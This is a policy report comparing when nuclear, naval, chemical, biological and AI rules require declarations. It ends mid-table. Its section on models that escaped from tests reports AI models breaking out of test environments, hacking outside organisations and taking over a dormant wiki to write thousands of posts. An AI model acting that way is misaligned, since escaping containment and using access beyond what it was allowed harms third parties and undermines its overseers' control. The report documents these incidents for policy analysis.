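The Schedule 1 deadline appears in an OPCW note (2020). The Schedule 2 thresholds come from the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, and the Schedule 3 thresholds come from the copy on the South African legal site acts.co.za. The forecasts for 2025 were due on 2 October and 1 November 2024, according to an OPCW report (2025).

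A government gives 61 days' notice of production at a Schedule 2 or 3 plant if it starts on 1 January, and 425 days' notice if it starts on 31 December. If a company changes its plans during the year, its government must declare the extra activity at least five days before it begins. That is short notice, but the Vienna Document does not require states to correct the deployment plans they submit under it at all.

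By the end of March, states report what their plants did in the previous year, and inspectors can compare this with the forecast. The convention also sets the declaration thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals at one-tenth of the quantities at which the OPCW may routinely inspect. A site that makes two tonnes of a chemical with a one-tonne threshold has to fill in a form, but it should not expect routine inspections until it reaches ten tonnes. This limits the burden on small producers while letting the OPCW see which of them are growing.

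Governments depend on private firms for these figures, so they need domestic laws that require firms to report them. In Britain, a company that fails to return its form without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, as does one that knowingly gives false information. The government's guidance on Schedule 3 forecasts, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), directs firms to an online database and a deadline set by legal notice.

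Of the 88 states that had declared facilities or activities for 2023 by the end of 2024, the OPCW found that only 68 (77%) had done so on time. But states have kept submitting forecasts under political conditions that ended other exchanges. The OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities at Schedule 2* (2025) lists 38 states that met the deadline of 1 November 2025, including three that had nothing to forecast. China, India, Iran, Russia and the United States are all on the list, although Russia had by then been absent from the Vienna Document's exchanges for more than three years.

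The likely explanation is that the forecasts reveal little of military value. They describe commercial plants, and a government secretly making nerve agent would leave that out of its forecast. The convention also exempts laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. A chemist could therefore do early research on a new agent without triggering a declaration, although developing it as a weapon would still be illegal.

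The schedules can also lag behind developments in chemistry. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which the schedules did not list. In 2019 states agreed to add these agents, and the change took effect on 7 June 2020. Using the agent as a weapon had already been illegal, but until that date no routine declaration covered it, including the annual forecast of listed items.

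### Biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allows work on vaccines and other protective measures. A small laboratory with ordinary equipment can do much of the dangerous work, so other states have nothing obvious to count. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information about laboratories every year.

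The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) describes how the exchange grew. The first version covered research centres with very high safety standards, unusual outbreaks of disease, the publication of research and contacts between scientists. In 1991 the parties added national biological defence research programmes, past offensive and defensive programmes, and vaccine factories. They have made only minor changes since. Of the regimes compared here, this exchange covers the earliest stage of a weapon's development, because the parties report research that may never lead to a weapon.

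The forms can also reveal a project long after it starts. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Confidence Building Measures*, states should submit them by 15 April, covering the previous calendar year. If a laboratory starts a project on 1 January 2026, the report is due 469 days later, on 15 April 2027. If it starts on 31 December 2026, the delay is 105 days. A rule with a very early trigger can therefore still produce outdated information if its drafter sets a slow deadline.

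The forms are also weaker than the declarations under other treaties. According to an automatic transcript by the United Nations (2025), the support unit's chief told delegates in August 2025 that the forms are neither declarations nor a substitute for verification. Review conferences have only urged states to submit them. The convention has no counterpart to the OPCW, and its support unit has four staff.

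Participation is improving. CBW Events' briefing *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 reports in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) shows that 108 of the 189 parties had reported that year by 12 September 2025. Only 67 had met the April deadline, though that was up from 39 in 2020, and 35 parties had never submitted a report.

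Governments marked about 65% of the 2025 reports as restricted, so only other parties could read them, and probably few did. The support unit surveyed about 60 national officials at a workshop in 2024. Of those who answered, 29% never looked at other countries' reports, 30% hardly ever did, and 7%, or about four people, did so regularly. A third spent more than two weeks preparing their own report. Many countries also told the unit that the responsible official had no legal authority to demand information from other ministries. British officials do have legal authority to demand forecasts from chemical companies.

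Shearer, Potter and colleagues conclude in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* that low participation, doubts about accuracy and completeness, restricted access and a lack of analysis have limited the forms' value. CBW Events points out that simpler forms might bring in more reports with less information in each, while more demanding forms might reduce the number of reports.

### The American projects of 2001

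The worst failure of biological reporting was the Soviet Union's. It signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. It took part in the information exchange from 1987 without revealing the programme. No form could have exposed it, since a government that breaks a ban will not report the breach. Drafters can learn more from a state that believed its work was legal and still did not report it.

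*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published in the New York Times on 4 September 2001, revealed that the United States had spent several years on secret biological research. The research copied the main steps a state or terrorist would take to build a biological arsenal. Officials said its purpose was to understand the threat. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) lists a facility for producing biological agents, a model of a biological bomb and plans to make a new strain of anthrax. The United States had not reported these projects in its annual forms.

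The White House confirmed the research the same day and called it purely defensive and lawful (RFE/RL 2001). Some American officials were less sure and told the Times that it tested the limits of the treaty. The facts could support either view, because most of the work of building a germ bomb is much the same whether the aim is to study it or use it. Outsiders therefore have to judge intent, and secrecy is one of the few pieces of evidence they have.

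The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001) made the best argument for early reporting of such work. It argued that other states will generally be reassured if a government routinely declares the location and general nature of its biodefence research. If they learn the same facts from a leak, the news can weaken restraint on borderline work and strengthen those in other governments who want weapons of their own. Such a declaration would not have required the United States to publish the design of the bomb or the genetics of the anthrax.

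The immediate damage was smaller than one would expect from this argument. Brugger found little international reaction, although the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that followed soon dominated the news. The longer-term damage is harder to measure. In July 2001 the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and visits to the convention. According to SIPRI, US unwillingness to open the projects to international scrutiny was an additional reason. The parties have not agreed on compulsory declarations since.

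States are still discussing the reporting forms for the Biological Weapons Convention. A working group on strengthening the convention had formally agreed on about 90% of its draft report by August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Russia wanted the group to consider its proposal that states report their military laboratories abroad. The group's next session is due to open on 7 December 2026, and its report goes to a review conference in 2027.

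### Why these regimes could start early

The table shows how much notice each duty gives if a state uses all the time allowed.

| Duty | Latest date for the report | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Code 3.1, 1976 version | Normally 180 days before nuclear material arrives | 180 days before operation |
| Code 3.1, modified version | Decision to build | The whole construction period |
| 1936 London Naval Treaty | 120 days before the keel | 120 days plus building time |
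| Chemical forecast, Schedule 1 | 2 October | 91 to 455 days before the activity |
| Chemical forecast, Schedules 2 and 3 | 1 November | 61 to 425 days, or 5 for later additions |
| Biological forms | 15 April of the following year | −105 to −469 days from the start of a project |

The naval rule would have given 54 months' notice of a battleship like the Bismarck, which took 50 months from keel-laying to commissioning. The longest notice under the Vienna Document is a little over twelve months.

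States could tolerate reporting enrichment plants, battleships and chemical factories early because each is a large object that stays in one place for years while people build or run it. A state that reports one early reveals little that others could not eventually find. The early report also gives inspectors, or a naval attaché, somewhere to look. The IAEA can check a plan against the building, and the OPCW can check a forecast against the chemicals in a tank.

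Biological research usually involves no such object. States report it because the convention bans the weapon, which makes the research suspect. A government that finds an undeclared anthrax laboratory in a neighbouring country will first suspect a treaty violation, so a state doing genuinely defensive work has a reason to report it in advance. This incentive has led about 60% of the parties to report, but the United States still did not mention its model bomb.

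The nuclear and chemical rules have the strictest duties and permanent inspectorates, and both combine a ban with something to inspect. By contrast, any state may build tanks, so nobody is suspicious when a neighbour designs one, and a design office contains nothing for inspectors to count. These differences probably explain, better than any special secrecy about tanks, why conventional arms control requires states to report weapons so late.

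AI is closest to the naval case. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, much as an attaché could watch a shipyard, and no treaty bans training a powerful model. But a state's report of a model's abilities would be at least as hard to check from outside as the reported weight of the Bismarck was.

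## The stage at which existing AI laws require a report

Existing AI laws require developers to report to a regulator instead of a rival state, mainly to protect public safety. These laws also have to set a trigger for reporting, which ranges from a plan to train a model to its public release. The European Union's rule applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, so American and Chinese developers that do so must report to the European Commission on models they train at home.

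### Planned training runs

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required reports unusually early, sometimes before training began. American companies would have had to report every quarter if they had carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP or planned one "within six months". Companies acquiring very large computing clusters would also have had to report. The department would then have sent each company questions, including about the ownership and protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests.

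Companies would have reported every three months on their plans for the next six, so the department would normally have heard of a run three to six months before it began, if the company had planned that far ahead. A company that cancelled a run could have left it out of the next report, so the government's information would rarely have been more than three months out of date.

The proposal rested on an October 2023 executive order, in which President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to demand information from AI companies. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, so the quarterly reporting duty never took effect. An executive order was a weak basis for a reporting regime because a new president could revoke it on the first day in office.

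### Notice before the main run

Of the AI laws now in force, the EU's AI Act requires a report at the earliest stage. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met".

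The second half of that condition makes the report due earlier. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that developers allocate computing power before a large run starts, so they can estimate the total by then. The Commission therefore expects them to make the estimate before the run and, if it exceeds the threshold, to send the notice within two weeks. A developer whose estimate is lower must keep monitoring its use of computing power in case the total grows.

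Suppose again that a model has a main run of 120 days and 30 days of post-training before staff begin to use it. If the developer makes its estimate just before the run starts, the notice is due on day 14, which is 136 days before the first internal use. Without the duty to estimate in advance, the timing of the notice would depend on how much compute the run uses. At a steady pace, a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP passes the threshold after six days, but a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP passes it only after 100. The duty therefore brings the notice forward most for models just above the threshold.

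The notice is short. The developer gives the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explains how it was estimated, which is less information than the Vienna Document requires for a tank. Developers who argue that their model poses no systemic risk despite its size must provide more. The Commission asks for their actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises them to add details such as the model's architecture and number of parameters. At this stage, the Commission may therefore learn more about these models than about those whose developers don't make this argument.

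The Commission also treats everything a developer does to a model after the main run as part of the same model. Months of further training can thus change what the model can do without creating a duty to send a new notice, although the developer must keep its technical documentation up to date. (Another company that modifies the model generally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power.)

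Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, must follow the short early report with a fuller "Model Report" to the regulator when they put a model on the market. According to Pistillo, of the research organisation Apollo Research, this report must describe how the developer has used the model, including any use in developing other models. It must also outline the techniques the developer intends to use on the model over the next six months.

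The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If a developer sends no notice, the Commission can classify the model itself and may impose a fine. But the Commission must first learn that the model exists, which is hard while the model is still in training.

### Release, and California's duty on internal use

Elsewhere, laws usually require a report when a developer releases a model. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new or substantially modified frontier model. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, so a model that only the developer's staff use does not require this report.

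SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their own models separately. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use.

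This is the clearest legal duty on internal deployment so far, but it is a weak form of declaration. The developer summarises its risk assessments, so the state need not learn which model staff are using, how large it is or when they started using it. The summary can also arrive late, because if staff begin using a model the day after one summary is sent, the next is not due for about three months. A model released after six weeks of internal use, as Claude Mythos Preview was, could reach customers before the state received any information about that use.

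Publication at release lets outsiders compare a developer's conduct with its promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). Either way, customers already had the model before anyone could raise the question.

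New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also centers its main duties on deployment. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. But these frameworks mostly describe a company's procedures and may not reveal what it is training.

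China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The underlying rules on algorithms set a deadline of ten working days after a service starts, but in practice regulators expect chatbot providers to finish the process before launch. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company could therefore use a new model in its own laboratory for a year without having to file anything under the measures.

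### Access before release

An American executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. If a developer released a model six weeks after its staff began using it, the government would get access twelve days into internal use at the earliest. If the developer kept the model in-house for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the earliest access would be about five months in.

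None of the three main bills before Congress is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the clearest trigger, as it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so the current arrangement may be less voluntary than the order suggests.

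The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill, as introduced in July, would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. An audit examines a company, so it does not have to wait for a release. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an earlier draft of the bill would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, possibly including California's duty on internal use. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

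The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, could apply at the earliest stage because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably see a model before it was finished. This arrangement is closer to resident inspection than to a declaration, and the government would depend less on what the company chooses to report and when.

The table shows how the existing rules and the abandoned American proposal apply to the same example, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and released six weeks after internal use begins. It assumes that every developer uses all the time allowed.

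| Rule | Trigger | Lead time before first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| US proposal of 2024, never in force | Run planned within six months | About 240 to 330 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Estimate made before the main run | At least 136 days |
| California, internal-use summary | Every three months | 0 to about −90 days |
| US order of June 2026, voluntary | Up to 30 days before release | −12 days at best |
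| California and New York | Release | −42 days |
| China, algorithm filing | Launch of a public service | −56 days, often earlier in practice |

For smaller models, the size threshold matters as much as the event that triggers a report. A developer planning to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to notify the EU before training, but the model would fall below the threshold in both American states.

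### What the EU Act leaves out

The EU's early reporting requirement has large exclusions. The Act does not apply to AI systems that a government or company uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Centre for Future Generations (2026), a European think tank, notes that the Act left targeting and lethal force to international humanitarian law and national rules. The think tank adds that a platform such as that of the American data company Palantir can operate on both the civilian and military sides without meaningful EU oversight.

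This exclusion covers AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models, so a company that sells the same model to banks and armies must still report it. But a defence ministry that trains a model solely for its own forces does not have to report it, because the model is never put on the market, even though such a model would matter most to an arms control agreement.

The EU AI Act's exclusions for research are harder to apply. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

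These provisions are hard to reconcile with Article 52, which requires a developer to send its notice before training, when the model is only a development project and the Act seems not to apply to it yet. The Commission answers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large training run. That works well enough for a model the developer intends to sell. If the developer intends to keep the model, or says it has not decided, the duty depends on whether internal use brings a model under the Act at all. Outsiders cannot observe that intention, just as the IAEA could not observe a decision in Tehran to build an enrichment plant.

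### The dispute over internal deployment

The argument that the Act does not cover internal deployment starts with its wording. The Act applies to AI *systems* that a company places on the market or puts into service, and putting into service includes a company's own use. For general-purpose *models*, the Act mentions only placing on the market. The recitals, which explain the Act but cannot override it, add that the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

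Pistillo sets out two ways around this. If "commercial activity" is read broadly, a company that makes a model available for its own business might count as placing it on the market. The Commission's guidelines give some support, since their examples of placing on the market include a model used for internal processes essential to a product or service. But Pistillo doubts that this fits the natural meaning of the phrase, and it would almost erase the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

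The better argument is that staff usually use a model together with tools, permissions and access to the company's code, and that combination is an AI system. According to the recitals, once a company puts a system containing its own model into service, the model counts as placed on the market. If that covers internal systems, as Pistillo argues, most models in serious internal use fall under the Act. On the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover a modest in-house tool but not the company's most capable model.

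The research exemption could still cover many of these models. Pistillo reads it narrowly because of the words "specifically" and "sole", so a model that a company also uses to write product code or answer customers would not qualify. The recitals separate scientific research from "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation. Under that law, scientific research is done under controlled conditions on less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, a small experiment to understand how models work would be exempt, but using a model to build the next commercial one would not.

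The analogy is helpful but far from conclusive. The EU's data protection law treats scientific research as a broad category that includes technological development and privately funded work, and a company's lawyers could just as easily cite that law. Even on Pistillo's reading, testing before internal deployment stays outside the Act. It is also unclear whether the Act covers a foreign developer that lets only staff outside the EU use a model, since the relevant provisions require that the system or its output be used in the Union.

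### Models that escaped from tests

Several incidents in 2026 made this a practical question. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. That model had not been released, and perhaps never would have been, so no release had triggered a report on it.

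Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Commission gained its enforcement powers two days later. In September Google acknowledged that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test.

The Commission learned of some of this late. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained of one escape that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web. The Act already requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Yet *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had filed no report on a May incident in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages.

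OpenAI did report another case, in which its agents had occupied a dormant German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts. The Commission would not give the date of that report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Fortune (2026) found that American law required no disclosure. California's incident rule probably would not have applied, because it mainly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

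In October the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the office judged the documents insufficient. Among other things, the office asked whether the companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

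It is unclear whether the Commission can win such a case. The Commission told Soares that developers must manage systemic risk from the start of a model's large training run until the model is retired. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation designed around the moment of sale.

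The Commission has the stronger argument for models that a company was preparing to release, because a duty to manage risk makes little sense if it starts only after the dangerous tests are over. Its argument looks weaker for a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by limiting any research exclusion to models that are contained, much as the chemicals regulation requires controlled conditions. A model that reached someone else's computers would then lose the exclusion that day, whatever its developer had intended.

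### What militaries report

Armed forces report very little about their AI models, even within their own countries. American civilian agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to. The defence act for 2025 requires annual reports to Congress until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for 2026 includes provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press. Because the annual reports concern weapons, they could leave out a model that plans operations or writes malicious code.

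Some internal reviews start much earlier. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain systems before formal development and again before fielding. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check, during the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, whether it would be lawful. No trigger in arms control comes earlier, but the protocol does not require states to share the result. Governments that carry out these reviews could add a declaration to their existing procedure.

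More than 50 states have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which the United States launched in 2023. It contains principles on matters such as testing and human responsibility, but does not require states to declare a model.

In practice, legislators often have to ask about military AI after the event. American forces struck a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 and killed at least 175 people. Investigations pointed to human failure rather than AI, but more than 120 members of Congress demanded to know what part AI had played in choosing targets. The Pentagon has confirmed that it uses "a variety of advanced AI tools" in Iran. That statement does not name the models or their developers or give the dates they were fielded, and no agreement entitled another state to ask for these details.

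## Whether AI declarations should cover training runs or only deployed models

An AI agreement could require a state to declare a large training run before it starts, a model when anyone first uses it (including the developer's own staff), or only the systems its forces have fielded. For the earlier example of a model with a 120-day main run and 30 days of post-training, a report before training gives other states at least 150 days' notice of first use. A report on first use gives no advance notice, and a report on fielding may arrive months after the developer's staff began using the model.

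Most people who want reports before training also want to limit or stop AI development. Those who want reports on internal use are mainly thinking of companies and their regulators. Few people argue in print that states should declare only deployed AI systems, but an agreement copied from conventional arms control would have that effect.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

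The most detailed proposal for declaring training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require states to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before they start. Smaller runs would need no report.

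The ban is strict enough that nobody could legally train another model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The reporting duty therefore covers only small and medium-sized runs. A drafter who wants declarations without a ban could use the same procedure but would need different compute thresholds, because the models that worry rival governments most are above the range the duty covers.

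The draft also counts post-training as a training run. A state planning to spend 5 × 10²² FLOP on improving an existing model would have to report the work beforehand, whereas the European Commission treats such work as part of the original model and asks for no new notice.

MIRI published two versions of the treaty in 2025. Both require the developer to hand over its training code and an estimate of the training run's FLOP, and to let officials examine its data under supervision. They differ in who learns about the run and who can stop it.

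| Question | Version with a 30-day review | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the run? | An international agency; silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, both in writing |
| Can the review take longer? | Yes, if the agency gives notice; a state can appeal against excessive delay | Yes, either inspector can withhold approval |
| What do other states learn? | Nothing, unless the agency finds a violation | The United States and China receive information on declared runs |
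| Who can grant exemptions? | The agency, with two-thirds of its executive council | The technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes it |

The third row matters most for a declaration. Under the 30-day version, a government learns about a rival's training run only if the run is illegal, which helps to enforce a limit but gives no warning of permitted runs. The other version warns the two leading powers of each other's runs, but a Chinese inspector would have to check an American company's training code against a list of approved techniques. Scher and colleagues accept that verification risks leaking sensitive information.

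For a developer with a big data centre, nearly all the notice of a training run would come from the 30-day waiting period. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. At the same efficiency, 10,000 chips would finish the larger run in about 28 hours. The four-month delay in the 1936 naval treaty similarly provided most of the notice if a ship was quick to build. If the rule required only that developers report before the run starts, they could do so an hour beforehand.

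An appendix sketches how states might reach such a treaty. Scher and colleagues call the sketch a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. In its second stage, well before any ban, the United States and China notify each other in advance of both major training runs and major deployments. They also exchange confidential yearly reports on the most consequential systems. These reports cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres, but omit weights and algorithms. This stage is the part of MIRI's work closest to an arms transparency agreement.

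### Other proposals that start during development

Several other treaty proposals put duties on developers once a training run passes a set size. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and finds that their thresholds differ widely.

| Proposal | Threshold | Time to reach it with 10,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | 10²¹ FLOP | Under 2 minutes |
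| Tolga Bilge | 10²³ FLOP | About 3 hours |
| Robert Trager and others | 10²⁴ FLOP | About 28 hours |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 12 days |

The last column uses MIRI's assumed efficiency. The highest threshold is 10,000 times the lowest, which suggests that these groups agree on what to count but not on how much is dangerous. Some add further limits, such as Bilge, which would let only an international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

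Scholefield and colleagues also propose a treaty, with a single compute threshold above which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, information security and company governance. The network could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Like MIRI's treaty, this goes well beyond telling other states what is happening.

The main reason to act before training is that once a model can cause serious harm, governments have to control its use as well as further training, and Scher and colleagues expect controls on use to be more invasive. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes a similar case for domestic law. It recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, because otherwise a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed.

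This is a good argument for early reports in a treaty that limits training, because somebody can stop the run. It is weaker for an agreement that only requires declarations. A government that hears about a rival's run in advance can protest, bargain or prepare, but the run goes ahead.

### Reports at first use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that companies may have strong reasons never to release their most advanced systems, so a duty tied to release might never apply to those systems. It points out that the rules in chemistry, biology, nuclear power and aviation cover how an organisation handles a dangerous product, even if the organisation never sells it.

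First use is hard to define because a developer's staff may use a stronger version of a model that the public already has. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) therefore counts a released model as being in internal use if the developer's version has extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. An agreement between states would need a similar clause.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* sorts the useful information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and considers the risks of disclosing each. It has regulators and the public in mind as readers. A rival government would care most about capabilities and usage, which a state would also be least willing to reveal. The rival would care less about the company's governance, but it might care about safety measures after the escapes of 2026.

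METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some indication of how much a developer would be willing to disclose. METR, which evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact the published version, and removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

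A declaration to a rival state would probably follow the same pattern. The declaring government might say that a new model was in use and roughly how capable it was, but would refuse to explain how its developers had achieved that capability. That may be enough for a short declaration, although the recipient would have to take the capability claim largely on trust.

### Reports on fielded systems only

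Declaring a system when it is fielded is attractive to a military because the system exists, its purpose is known, and the military does not have to report failed experiments. Miotto suggests that states draw on the Vienna Document for military AI. An agreement that did so would also require declarations only at fielding, unless the drafters changed that rule.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes an even later trigger, though for reports to a country's own legislature. The government would notify the legislature about offensive AI operations that could harm civilians, confirming only that an internal review had taken place and what it concluded about proportionality. The underlying evidence would stay secret. This partly answers the secrecy objection, and states might accept similarly limited reports from one another.

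The proposal acknowledges that if the duty begins when the government makes an internal finding about an operation, officials can avoid it by never making the finding. The suggested remedy is to require notice when somebody authorises the operation, and to make the government give reasons whenever it claims an exclusion. Using "fielding" as the trigger for AI declarations creates the same problem. An army has to hand a tank over to a regiment, but a headquarters could use a model for a year as a "trial" without anyone formally accepting it into service.

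Some specialists in military AI favour openness before systems are deployed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) accepts that the time for AI arms control may not have come and turns to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of limits. It takes up a 2020 proposal by Michael Horowitz and others for leading AI countries to be more open about research and development for military systems. This openness would begin earlier than reporting under the Vienna Document, but the proposal is a goal for negotiators and does not specify what would trigger a report.

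### What the UN talks have produced

The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI was never a reporting agreement, and its future is doubtful. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the United States has suspended its work on the Declaration, although it had won considerable support among like-minded states.

In the wider UN discussion of military AI, states are still mostly debating which forum to use. General Assembly resolution 80/58, from December 2025, set up informal exchanges on the subject, and states met in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. Most wanted a permanent UN process. Several thought a future working group should concentrate on specific subjects such as confidence-building measures, and states could propose declarations there.

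The large powers are divided. China voted for the resolution and attended. Russia voted against it but also attended, and wants any dialogue to work by consensus, which would give every state a veto. The United States voted against it and did not attend. It had argued that letting the UN determine the future of AI would violate national sovereignty. According to Just Security, the current US administration will almost certainly not take part in such a process. A UN agreement on AI declarations might therefore begin without the country with the strongest models.

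Separate talks deal with lethal autonomous weapons. On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines them, which AFP described as a first step towards possible treaty negotiations (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). In November the states committed to developing regulations by 2028. Russian opposition weakened that outcome, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026). None of this obliges a state to declare an AI system, whether in development or in use.

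Two smaller initiatives might help later. The UN's disarmament research institute announced a forum on military AI in October 2026, along with voluntary guidelines for industry. All five major nuclear powers, including the United States, have helped to fund the centre that runs it. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) also mentions a September proposal for an American–Chinese alert system for AI problems that could threaten national security. Under such a system, each state would tell the other when something had gone wrong, but would not necessarily have to reveal which models it has.

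### How much a late report misses

Late reports do more harm for AI than for tanks because models improve so quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

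If a report comes *m* months late, the horizon of the newest models has grown in the meantime by a factor of

2^(*m* / 3.6).

Over six months, the length of the tasks that models can handle would grow by a factor of 2^1.67, or about 3.2. By the time a government learned of a model that could handle a one-day task, it would face models that could handle tasks of about three days. The table also includes a slower, hypothetical doubling time of eight months.

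| Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
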